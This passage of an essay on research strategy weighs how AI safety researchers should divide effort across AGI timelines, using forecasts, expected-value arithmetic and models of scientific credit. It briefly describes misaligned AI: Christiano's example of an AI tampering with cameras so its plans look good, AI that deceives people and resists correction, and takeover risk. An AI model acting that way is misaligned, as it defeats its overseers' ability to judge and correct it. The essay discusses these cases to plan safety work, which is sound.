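Taylor and MacAskill advise different groups to focus on different timelines. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start at once should probably focus on the shorter timelines, because they may well clear the 30–50% bar. Funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and a slower transition might give them time to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that are still under human control. People whose work would improve the future after takeover has been avoided should, tentatively, focus on something like 2045. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, which Taylor and MacAskill think is more likely if AI arrives late.

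The estimates are fragile, and the authors call several of them "illegible guesses". Before doing the exercise, they expected the future to be worth most on long timelines, and they think a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked short timelines highest. They consider the general point about the value of the future more important than the estimates. But the advice for people who can start now doesn't depend much on the estimates. If the 2027 future were the most valuable, the case for those people to work on it would only get stronger.

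### Ord and Greenblatt

Ord argues in his essay that the people most concerned about AI are probably underrating work that takes five years or more. He calculates that writing another book would keep about 80% of its value if there were a one-in-five chance of AI arriving first. This implies that the book needs to be only 1.25 times as good as something that pays off immediately, or twice as good at even odds. He says it isn't unusual for someone's best option to be several times better than their second best, and he guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

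Ord's examples come from his own experience. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared AGI was too close, but the book had time to have an effect. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. A multiplier of that size easily makes up for a 20% chance of being too late. But both projects succeeded, and many books and organisations never find an audience. To compare a ten-year project with a two-year one, a researcher needs to know how often such projects work, and Ord doesn't give a figure.

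In a comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with its apparent thesis that people should take a wide range of dates seriously, but he thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. If AI comes soon, he argued, the danger is greater and fewer people will have worked on the problem. He also thinks it is easier to target work at a world that looks like the present one, and that concrete, immediate problems probably make for clearer thinking. At the time, he gave full automation of AI research and development a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

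That seems far from Ord's one in five within five years, but some of the gap comes from definitions. Ord is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, which may come some time after AI can do its own research. The two are closer on when the important decisions will happen. In a conversation that tlevin reports, Greenblatt endorsed placing only 15% of them before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. tlevin then weights these figures by how much leverage a person has in each period. Assuming three times as much leverage before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036 as in 2029–2036, raises the share before 2029 from 15% to 44%.

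Those multipliers are crude, but starting work at once beats the master's degree as long as leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times what it is in the following eight years. Greenblatt's reasons don't have to be very strong to justify a ratio that high. The calculation does assume that a new graduate can do as much in 2027 as in 2035, which seems to overstate the value of starting work at once.

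Greenblatt also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay useful if AI takes longer, and thinks work aimed at long timelines transfers less well to short ones. In the example with 100 researchers and a 40% chance of early arrival, the best split was 40 on the short scenario and 60 on the long one. If each unit of short-scenario effort also counts as half a unit on the long one, with no spillover the other way, the best split becomes about 76 to 24. Most researchers would then work on the less likely scenario, as Greenblatt recommends, but about a quarter would still work on the other.

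Some work probably transfers better than other work. A method for monitoring AI agents, and the team that built it, could still be useful in 2035, but a campaign built around a 2028 date probably wouldn't be. Ord warns that people concerned about AI risk may have lost influence by then because AI hasn't transformed the world as they predicted. He also advises against compromising one's values to win over the people now running the leading companies and governments, because someone else may be in charge by the time it matters.

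Greenblatt takes seriously the counterargument that more people should focus on long timelines if a large share of the work should go towards improving the future rather than preventing takeover, and if that work has more leverage on long timelines. He currently accepts neither premise but says he is very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill lean towards the premise about leverage.

### Reasons on each side

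In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney considers where people can do more good, leaving aside which dates are likely. Delaney adds to the case for short timelines that switching from short-timeline work to long-timeline work is easier than the reverse, because people will have time to make a new plan if advanced AI arrives late. Other considerations favor long timelines. Many people in the field are still junior and will have more influence later. Some work, possibly including some international agreements, has to happen in stages. And if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules, people may have better luck with a later one.

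Two of his considerations favor different scenarios, depending on how likely a person thinks an AI catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it unlikely may find that most of the danger lies in scenarios where AI arrives unusually soon, and should work on those. But a person who thinks it very likely may expect catastrophe in the early scenarios whatever anyone does, and should work on later ones, where it might still be prevented.

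A logistic curve, which Delaney mentions, fits both cases. On this curve, a fixed amount of effort changes the probability of catastrophe, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p), so effort does the most good when the odds are even and very little when the result is nearly certain. For an optimist who puts the risk at 20% if AI comes early and 2% if it comes late, effort does about eight times as much good in the early world. For a pessimist who puts those risks at 99% and 80%, it does about sixteen times as much good in the late world. Two researchers with the same timelines could therefore reasonably commit to different scenarios because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

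Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines a bit stronger, and suggests focusing on roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That would be around 2029 for Greenblatt and some time between 2031 and 2038 for Ord. Delaney calls this simplistic, and wants people in leading AI companies and important government jobs to aim earlier and high-school students to aim later, even if they all agree about the probabilities. A commenter on his post wanted more detail, in a table with specific projects as rows, timelines as columns and rough estimates of leverage in the cells. That would show which projects look good whatever the date, and where the field is doing too little.

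### Can work for late arrival wait?

A popular argument for focusing on short timelines is that if AI is coming soon, the work to prepare for it has to happen now, whereas if it is coming late, there will be time to prepare later. On this view, everyone should do the urgent work first and turn to the rest later if the world survives.

Some work should clearly wait. A two-year project to design rules for whichever company leads in 2035 doesn't need to start until 2033, and waiting will improve it because people will know by then which company that is. tlevin makes the related point that research aimed at long timelines has to speculate about conditions that may be very different from today's.

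Work that takes many years in sequence is different, because a late start can keep it from finishing in time. If transformative AI arrives in 2035 and a treaty takes eight years to negotiate, diplomats who start in 2027 finish in time and diplomats who start in 2030 don't. Nobody knows the date in advance, so suppose instead that transformative AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, which is roughly in line with Ord's forecast. An eight-year project that starts now has a 66% chance of finishing before AI arrives. If it starts three years later, the chance is 57%. The delay reduces the project's expected value by about a seventh. If three years of urgent work would do more good than that, the urgent work should come first.

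Starting late does more harm when a project's growth compounds. Taylor and MacAskill put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and many of the people for AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. A project that grows at that rate and starts three years late will be 25% to 49% smaller on any given date than if it had started on time. New research fields, political movements and the training of researchers who go on to train others probably grow this way. Delaney likes the argument that it is easier to switch from short timelines to long ones, but makes an exception for this kind of work because nobody can rush it at the end.

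If the chance of AI arriving within the next few years stays the same, the argument for doing the urgent work first will be as strong in 2030 or 2033 as it is now. A field that kept following that argument would never start the slow work. To avoid this, researchers would have to decide in advance when to start it, or some would have to start now while others do the urgent work.

Researchers would do better to sort projects by how long they take than by which scenario they serve. They can put off a short project for a late scenario, but they can't delay a long one much if it is to be finished in time. Automated researchers might shorten some long projects, provided those projects are slow because they need more thinking and not because they require winning people's trust.

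Fear of being too late also leads people to drop good projects. *Enough about AI timelines* describes people who abandon work that might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster. The replacement is usually worse, which is why they weren't already doing it, and it may achieve less even over the same period.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model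 had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

All of the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development down. The group had explained in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that it would forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A researcher planning her career has to allow for the chance that AI will advance more slowly. The forecasters are calling for a pause, and somebody who works towards one is trying to change the probabilities that Kidd's exercise takes as given.

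Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the group has gone slightly too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and complains that people use "timelines" for anything from the automation of AI research to human extinction. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings are only about how quickly AI is taking over AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that this may happen soon, but expect things like a lack of data to hold up progress in other fields. If they are right, METR's report is little help in predicting when AI will surpass experts at everything else.

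Some forecasts are much longer. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether AGI predictions can be scored, contrasts two forecasts. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May using a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform the top tenth of experts at non-physical work for no more than five times what a person costs. The panel's median forecast was 2050.

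| Forecast | What it predicts | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 if nobody slows down |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 if nobody slows down |
| Mowshowitz, November | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
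| Greenblatt, as tlevin gave it in June | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 |
| Ord, March | AI that doubles technological progress and could take over if misaligned | About 20% within five years, median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, as Lee reports it | AI that outperforms top experts at non-physical work at limited cost | Median 2050 |

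The earliest and latest dates in the table are more than twenty years apart, but some of these people could be right at the same time. AI could take over AI research in 2027, start doubling the pace of technological progress in the 2030s, and take until 2050 to do every expert's job cheaply. The dates of the surveys also matter, because the panel answered months before METR's report. Newspaper headlines tend to give the early end of the range. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, but someone can say that and still think it probably won't.

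Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took between six and eighteen. But someone could predict the next 18 months of AI capabilities correctly and still misjudge how soon those capabilities will transform the world, which is what Ord is trying to forecast.

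In the invented table of plans, the researcher should give up the doctorate once she thinks 2030 is more likely than not. She probably should if she trusts Lifland and colleagues and doesn't expect a slowdown, but not if she trusts Ord. A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also undermine the case for the monitoring job, since she expects that job to take up to two years to produce anything useful. For a newcomer, the earliest scenario may be highly probable but offer almost no leverage. An experienced researcher who already works at a leading AI company is in a much better position to commit to it.

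Mowshowitz proposes that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. Hardly any individual's plan could pass this test. A doctorate takes too long if advanced AI arrives in 2027, and an emergency project at an AI company may be useless if it arrives in 2040. The test is much more reasonable for the field as a whole, which can fund both.

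## Acting on a scenario without coming to believe it

In the invented table of plans, the doctorate scored highest even though it was worth nothing if AI arrived in 2030, the most likely of the three years. A researcher who follows the table will spend years on work she thinks has a 40% chance of coming too late. She might keep that number in mind throughout, or she might gradually come to feel that AI won't arrive in 2030, because her work makes more sense if it doesn't, and then overlook evidence that should make her leave the doctorate.

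### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes the phrase "play to your outs" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where it means acting on a possibility the player doesn't expect. Ladish advises a player who is far behind to work out which cards could still win the game (the "outs") and to plan for one of them turning up, even if that is quite unlikely. Players in that position are tempted to limit the damage instead, which almost always ends in a slower defeat.

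Suppose a player has forty cards left in her deck, and four of them could win her the game. If she defends, she survives two more turns and then loses no matter what she draws. If she attacks, she wins only when the next card is one of those four, and otherwise loses at once. Attacking gives her a 10% chance of winning, so she should attack while still expecting to lose.

This is ordinary expected-value reasoning. Let p be the probability that the favourable possibility is real. If it is, the bold move does better than the cautious one by some amount g. If it isn't, the bold move does worse by h. The bold move is the right one when

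p × g > (1 − p) × h

When the game is lost without the card, h is zero and the bold move is better however small p is, so the player can choose as though the card were coming. But if the bold move does any damage when the card doesn't come, p matters again. With p at 10%, g has to be more than nine times h for the bold move to be better.

AI safety researchers are rarely in the card player's position. Most of them could do other work that would help in likelier scenarios, and they lose that benefit if they give it up to play for an out. They also don't know what all the outs are, a point several commenters on Ladish's post pressed. What looks like an out may not be one, and playing for it may ruin others the player hasn't noticed. Another commenter pointed out that one possible out is that the position isn't as bad as it looks, in which case sensible ordinary play is usually better. Suppose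 the bold plan has a 5% chance of working, but there is also a 20% chance that the player has misjudged the position and would win half the time by playing normally. Normal play then wins 10% of the time, twice as often as the bold plan.

Ladish accepts much of this. He says people without outs should spend most of their time looking for them, and in the comments he says he doesn't currently know of one. He works on things a future out might need. One commenter worried that talk of outs might push a few people into dangerous plans, and that a few would be enough to do great damage, since that is much easier than solving the problem. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but replied that people drawn to rash schemes tend to carry them out badly.

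### Assumptions that pile up

Ladish was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued that humanity was very likely doomed and should aim to "die with dignity". Yudkowsky measures dignity by the log odds of survival. On that scale, improving the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000 counts as much as going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, which gives people something to work for when success seems out of reach. Yudkowsky published this on April Fool's Day, but Ladish has heard him say nearly all of it at other times. Ladish thinks they recommend the same strategy and differ only about which attitude keeps people motivated.

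Yudkowsky imagines someone with a clever scheme who reasons that everyone will die if it fails, so people might as well act as if it will work. He thinks this is a bad mistake, most basically because the particular miracle somebody has bet on is unlikely to be what saves humanity. If humanity survives, he expects it will be because something else went unexpectedly well and people who had kept facing their real situation were ready to use it.

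Yudkowsky adds that in practice people don't stop at one such assumption. When they meet another unwelcome fact, they again say that it would mean doom if true and assume it away too, and few keep count of how often they have done this. If there were a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, he says, a person could use it only once.

He also thinks plans in a field this new fail far more often than they seem likely to, and that desperate schemes often do harm by drawing effort away from people who are working on the problem as they actually expect it to be.

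Simple arithmetic supports his point about assumptions piling up. A researcher who builds monitoring tools might have a plan that works only if AI arrives by 2030, today's monitoring methods work on it, and the company he advises is in the lead. If he gives each assumption a 50% chance and they are independent, all three hold with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If he notices only the first, he will think his plan has a 50% chance of working. He would then value a project worth 100 if all three hold, and nothing otherwise, at 50 and choose it over a safe one worth 20, even though its expected value is 12.5.

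His three assumptions probably aren't independent, which makes it more likely that they all hold. The sooner AI arrives, the more it will resemble today's models and the less time competitors will have to overtake the leader. If the first assumption has a 50% chance, and each of the other two has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is 32%, still well short of 50%. He can only calculate this if he has listed all three.

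"Only once" therefore seems too strict. A researcher can rely on several uncertain things as long as she multiplies their probabilities. Ladish separates "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for anyone to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things of the second kind, so it is reasonable to work on one even if the others look doubtful. Suppose a plan needs three things that each have a 50% chance, and a researcher can raise one of them to 60%. The plan's chance of success then rises from 12.5% to 15%, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. That may well be worth a career, but she would overestimate the gain as ten points if she took the other two things for granted.

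*A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), a review of both posts, raises the concern that talk of outs may make people look for a complete route to victory. A Magic player who read the draft said that playing to his outs might mean counting on a 10% event and then an independent 30% one, for a combined chance of 3%. The review suggests that many useful contributions aren't whole plans. Understanding AI models somewhat better would help in many futures, and people can work on it without believing in a particular one.

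TsviBT (2026), in *FAQ*, uses the idea of outs to defend one of the slowest bets in the field. The proposal is to develop reprogenetics, meaning genetic technology that would let parents have more intelligent children, who might then find a way to handle AI. TsviBT concedes that this is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. But suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet, and that work done now would make the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived between those dates:

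0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.05

The work lowers the risk by about five percentage points, even though there is an 87% chance that AGI arrives before year 40. If the chance of AGI arriving is 10% a year, the work still lowers the risk by about one percentage point.

This is a good demonstration that work for an unlikely scenario can be worth doing, but the calculation assumes that the finished plan would make the world safe and that AGI would otherwise be fatal. If the first assumption has a 30% chance of being true and the second a 50% chance, five points become about 0.8. TsviBT acknowledges that some of the arguments depend on alignment being very difficult, so readers can substitute other numbers.

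### Planning a puzzle in advance

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, has watched people make assumptions of this kind out loud while working on *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing words around. Players normally solve the puzzles by experimenting, but Arnold asked people to write down a complete solution before making a move, with a probability for each step.

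He ran the exercise one to one with three fairly junior alignment researchers. Each decided that a hard level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, then gave that assumption a probability of around 70%. When the plan based on it failed, they found another assumption they wouldn't normally have believed and gave it about 70% too. Each researcher did this three times (one went down to 60% after a failure), and all nine predictions were wrong. If the true chance had been 70% each time, and the attempts were independent, nine failures in a row would happen about twice in 100,000 trials. Attempts by the same person at the same level aren't independent, but it is hard to believe that 70% was anywhere near right.

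Still, this is an anecdote about three people. Arnold ran the sessions himself, had no comparison group and described them some months later. A later group that included more experienced people did better. One solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given himself a suitably low chance of success. A third put his chances at about 50% on each of three attempts and was surprised every time by the kind of mistake he made.

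One commenter raised the more interesting objection that someone playing a puzzle game knows the level has a solution, so if she has ruled out everything except X, it makes sense to believe X. The three researchers went wrong in thinking they had ruled out everything else. With AI, nobody knows that there is a solution within reach, so a planner who reasons the same way can be wrong both about having ruled out the alternatives and about there being a solution to find. Another commenter proposed mixing in impossible levels and asking people to solve each level or prove it impossible. That would be a much better test of the habit Yudkowsky describes, and nobody seems to have run it.

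### Christiano's gamble

By contrast, Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) gives an example of a stated bet. He wanted a training method that, however neural networks turn out to work, would avoid the worst kind of misalignment, in which an AI deceives people and resists correction. He would propose a method, then try to think of a plausible story in which it fails. For example, people could train an AI to choose plans by rating predicted videos of the results. An AI that understood the world better than its raters might find a plan that tampers with the cameras, so that the video looks wonderful whatever is really happening. That story was enough for him to rule the method out and look for another.

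He guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell such a story. He was willing to accept those odds, partly because failure would also be useful. It would probably leave him with simple "hard cases" in which misalignment seems inevitable, and other researchers might learn from them what makes the problem difficult. He admitted that his optimism came largely from intuition and listed feasibility among his biggest concerns. He also gave roughly even odds that no big theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted the field to pursue theory and experiments at the same time.

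Christiano assumed the worst about AI models, so his bet wasn't comfortable in Ladish's sense. His optimistic assumption was that the problem can be solved at all, and he gave a probability for it.

His views have changed since then. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explains why he has returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director, with Jacob Hilton staying on as vice-president of research. The plan is to find explanations of how neural networks produce their behaviour, use them to predict how a model will act in new situations, and train against the bad cases. He says this relies on two bets. He thinks the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely to be true. He gives below even odds to the second, that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon.

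Overall, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. The earlier 25–50% was for a method that looks sound on paper, with no deadline, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. He estimates that the next few years of work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and considers that an exceptional opportunity.

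The scenario he is preparing for isn't the one he expects, either. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and calls his project a backup for that case. He now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding and a little into fundamentally new methods, but he has chosen to lead some of the work on new methods. He still spends one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also serves as a hedge.

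Because the bet is specific, he thinks that if it is failing, there is a significant chance he will find out within 6 to 12 months. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, someone replying for the organisation writes that the team is prepared to give up a method if it doesn't scale as well as training itself. The same reply acknowledges that the team can't yet explain even the simplest networks, which they can tell because they have a fairly precise idea of what would count as an explanation.

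### Why it is hard to stop

One player who commented on Arnold's exercise had spent hours on the game's last level with a plan that solved everything except one obstacle. The eventual solution didn't involve getting past that obstacle, and the player felt they should have dropped the plan much sooner.

Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw had business students divide research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students who learned that their own choice had done badly gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice from someone else. A researcher who picked her own scenario is in the same position as the first group. Itamar Simonson and Staw tested remedies in 1992 and found that people moved away from a losing product more readily if they had a minimum target beforehand and would change policy if the product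 missed it. Judging people by how they made the decision instead of by how it turned out also helped. These were short exercises with invented companies, and giving up several years of one's own research is presumably harder.

Arguing for a scenario can also change what a person believes. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele studied experienced debaters at international competitions that assign sides at random. The debaters shifted their factual beliefs towards their assigned side and became more confident in it. Hearing the other side for an hour didn't remove the effect, and neither did larger rewards for accuracy. A researcher who has spent three years writing grant applications about late arrival should be a little suspicious of her own timelines if a weekend of debating can shift the beliefs of people who know their side was chosen at random.

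Belief may still be useful, though. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenters did more to improve their groups' thinking. The experiment measured the effect on listeners, so it doesn't show that an assigned advocate reasons worse herself. But it is some reason to doubt that a field could cover an unpopular scenario just by assigning people to it. According to the 2025 review, probably not many people can give something very low odds and stay motivated to do it, so they might aim to play their outs as well as possible, which they can achieve. In some models, a group also learns more when some of its members are stubborn. None of this requires the researcher to be wrong about the odds, as Christiano's 10% shows.

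### What to write down

Arnold is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were false. They should do this before starting, while they have nothing to defend. The table compares Christiano's published bet with a note the doctoral student might write using the invented probabilities from earlier.

| | Christiano in 2026 | Doctoral student |
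|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Neural networks have good explanations, and finding them isn't much harder than training | Transformative AI doesn't arrive by 2030 |
| Probability | First part very likely, second part under 50%; about 10% for the full goal in time | 60% |
| What would count against it | Methods that scale worse than training | A leading company replaces its human AI researchers by the end of 2027 |
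| Review | A significant chance of recognising failure within 6–12 months | January 2028, or earlier if the event happens |

The third row is the hardest to fill in because a useful observation has to be much more likely if the assumption is false than if it is true. Suppose the student thinks there is an 80% chance of seeing a company replace its researchers by the end of 2027 if transformative AI is coming by 2030, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If it happens, her probability for 2030 should rise from 40% to 73%. At that probability, the monitoring job beats the doctorate in the earlier table, though she would need to score both plans again based on her situation at the time. If it doesn't happen, her probability should fall to 14%, and she can carry on with more confidence. An event that is about equally likely in both cases, such as another impressive model release, shouldn't change her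 estimate much. Organisations use similar signposts and have planning departments to watch for them. A student doesn't, so she could give the note to a friend who doesn't share her scenario and ask them to bring it to the review.

How often a researcher should review her plans depends on how quickly things could change. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published in November, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. For someone who accepts this estimate and reviews her plans once a year, there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives before her first review. If the risk is spread evenly, reviewing every three months reduces that chance to about 10%. On those odds, the student's review date of January 2028 is much too late, so she should choose an earlier one or explain why she disagrees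 with the odds. Between reviews, she can set the question aside and work on her thesis.

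## How credit spreads scientists across rival approaches

The doctoral student picked her scenario by asking where she would do the most good. Most researchers also want recognition, a job and the respect of their colleagues. Since 1990, some philosophers of science have argued that these motives can help a field divide its work, because someone who wants credit has a reason to avoid a crowded problem.

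Philip Kitcher opened the discussion in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with an invented episode from the history of chemistry. In 1787, an experiment by Antoine Lavoisier shifts the evidence from 51–49 in favour of the old phlogiston theory to 51–49 in favour of his own new chemistry. If every chemist follows the evidence, the whole profession changes sides almost at once. Anyone directing the chemists would have wanted some of them working on each theory, both before and after the experiment.

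A chemist could believe one theory and work on the other, much as the student works on late arrival while giving 2030 a 40% chance. But Kitcher thinks that someone who wants to find the truth through her own work has no more reason to pursue the weaker theory than to believe it. She gets a reason only when she considers what the other chemists are doing.

### Two methods and one prize

In Kitcher's main example, a group of chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of toy parts. They agree that a chemist working alone would have a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays and fail, because only model-building would have worked.

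If n people use the first method, Kitcher gives it a chance of success of

p₁ × (1 − exp(−kn))

where p₁ is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly it responds to extra people. The other N − n people give the second method a chance of p₂ × (1 − exp(−k(N − n))). He assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, which he admits is a real simplification in chemistry. For rival AI scenarios it is simply true, because only one of them will happen. If p₁ is the 0.6 probability of the long scenario, p₂ is the 0.4 probability of the short one, N is 100 and k is 0.02, Kitcher's model turns into the earlier example with 100 researchers.

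The field does best when nobody could add more by moving, which means that the last person on each scenario makes the same marginal contribution:

p₁ × k × exp(−kn) = p₂ × k × exp(−k(N − n))

Taking logarithms and solving for n gives

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With these numbers, n is 2.405 / 0.04, or about 60, which leaves 40 people for the short scenario. By the same formula, a field of 100 should work on both scenarios unless one is more than about 7.4 times as likely as the other, but a field of 20 should put everybody on the long one.

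Suppose each researcher wants to be working on whatever turns out to succeed. Someone who ignores her colleagues chooses the long scenario, because one person has a 1.2% chance of success there and a 0.8% chance on the short one. If she takes her colleagues into account, the long scenario looks even better, since joining 99 people already there gives her a 52% chance of being on the successful side. All 100 researchers reason the same way, so the field ends up with a 52% chance of success.

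Kitcher compares such people with ruthless egoists who want a coveted prize. If a method succeeds, everyone who used it has an equal chance of winning the prize, so an egoist cares about the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. When all 100 work on the long scenario, each has a 0.52% chance of the prize. The first to leave for the short scenario has a 0.79% chance, so she leaves, even though she thinks the short scenario is the less likely one. Others follow her until the average return is the same on both sides:

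p₁ × (1 − exp(−kn)) / n = p₂ × (1 − exp(−k(N − n))) / (N − n)

This happens when about 26 people work on the short scenario and 74 on the long one. The field's chance of success is then 0.626, compared with 0.640 for the best split. With ambitious researchers, the field therefore avoids almost nine tenths of the loss that high-minded researchers cause by crowding together.

The number of researchers on the short scenario stops at 26 instead of 40 because credit depends on the average return, while the best split for the field depends on the marginal return. At the 26/74 split, an extra researcher would raise the field's chance of success by 0.48 percentage points on the short scenario and by 0.27 on the long one, but her own chance of the prize is about 0.6% on either. On the long scenario, more than half of that chance comes at the expense of colleagues. A prize 27% larger for success in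 the short scenario would bring the split to 40/60. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) describes a similar result by Kleinberg and Oren, that research communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to ensure that somebody solves them.

Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of researchers. Suppose that each scenario needs 30 researchers for the best chance of success, and that the first few achieve very little. A 60/40 split would guarantee success whichever scenario came true, and it would be stable once the field reached it. But if everyone starts on the long scenario, a researcher who switches alone cuts her chance of the prize from 0.6% to 0.13%, so nobody switches and the field's chance of success stays at 60%. On Kitcher's formula, if six researchers switched together, each would raise her chance to 0.69%, and others would then have a reason to follow. He concludes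 that some local autocracy can be useful, because a laboratory head who changes direction can bring a whole team along.

### Paying only the first

Under the priority rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and anyone who makes it later gets little or nothing. Michael Strevens (2003) explains the rule in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* as a way of allocating researchers among programmes to maximise the benefit to society.

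Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards scientists for how much they add to their own programme's chance of success. Under either scheme, some scientists work on the less promising programme. The priority rule draws more scientists to the more promising one than Marge does, and Strevens argues that this is closer to what society needs when a second success would be worth little.

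A hypothetical race between two ways of monitoring AI models shows why. With unlimited staff, the first would have a 60% chance of working and the second a 40% chance, independently of each other. A hundred researchers split between them, with the same diminishing returns as before. Both methods could succeed, whereas two scenarios could not both come true, and the field needs only one working method. If both would succeed, each is equally likely to finish first.

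| What researchers seek | People on the favourite | People on the other method | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for raising their own method's chance of success (Marge) | 60 | 40 | 0.547 |
| Credit for raising their method's chance of succeeding first | 63 | 37 | 0.549 |
| The best result for the field | 70 | 30 | 0.551 |

A success on the weaker method often adds nothing, because the stronger method has succeeded too. Marge still rewards that success, while the priority rule rewards it only if it comes first. In this example, the priority rule divides people between the methods better than Marge does, but the improvement is tiny.

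This advantage disappears when the choice is between scenarios. Someone preparing for early arrival can't beat a colleague preparing for late arrival, because only one of them will turn out to have worked on the right scenario. Marge already gives the ideal 40/60 split in that case. The priority rule matters among people working on the same scenario, and even there its main condition may not hold. If two monitoring methods each miss 10% of dangerous behaviour, and their misses are independent, using both leaves only 1% undetected, so whoever develops the second method deserves more than a runner-up's credit.

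Races also affect the quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein modelled scientists who choose how long to develop a project while worrying that a rival will publish first. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so scientists rush them most and do them worst. Hill and Stein found the same pattern when they tested this in structural biology. But *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016) points out that society can benefit when many people join a race, because they solve the problem sooner. Speed matters a great deal if AI arrives early, but a rushed safety method may fail when people rely on it.

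Credit doesn't always go to the first discoverer, either. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that quantum mechanics can't rest on hidden variables, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell became famous for finding the same flaw in the 1960s. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, use this case to argue that people credit whoever they first hear about. They simulated communities of 100 scientists in which two people make the same discovery at the same time and news of it spreads through personal connections. Well-connected veterans got the credit most often. When one social group entered the field later than another, members of the earlier group won 42% of contests against the newcomers and lost 17%, though everyone in the model was equally skilled. Such a field may not reward people for moving to a neglected problem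 if few of their colleagues would hear about the results.

Other ways of dividing credit might avoid some of these problems. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu, 2023) shows that an unequal split between the person who makes a breakthrough and their collaborators can produce an efficient amount of research, even when nobody can observe how hard the others worked. If nobody can tell who made the breakthrough, credit based on each person's effort when the breakthrough happens is enough. Both schemes still need a recognisable breakthrough.

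### When scientists can't see the whole field

Kitcher anticipated the objection that scientists don't know the probabilities in his model. He replied that they do informally judge that too many people are using one method, or that another is hopeless without more staff, and that he had simply put numbers on these judgements.

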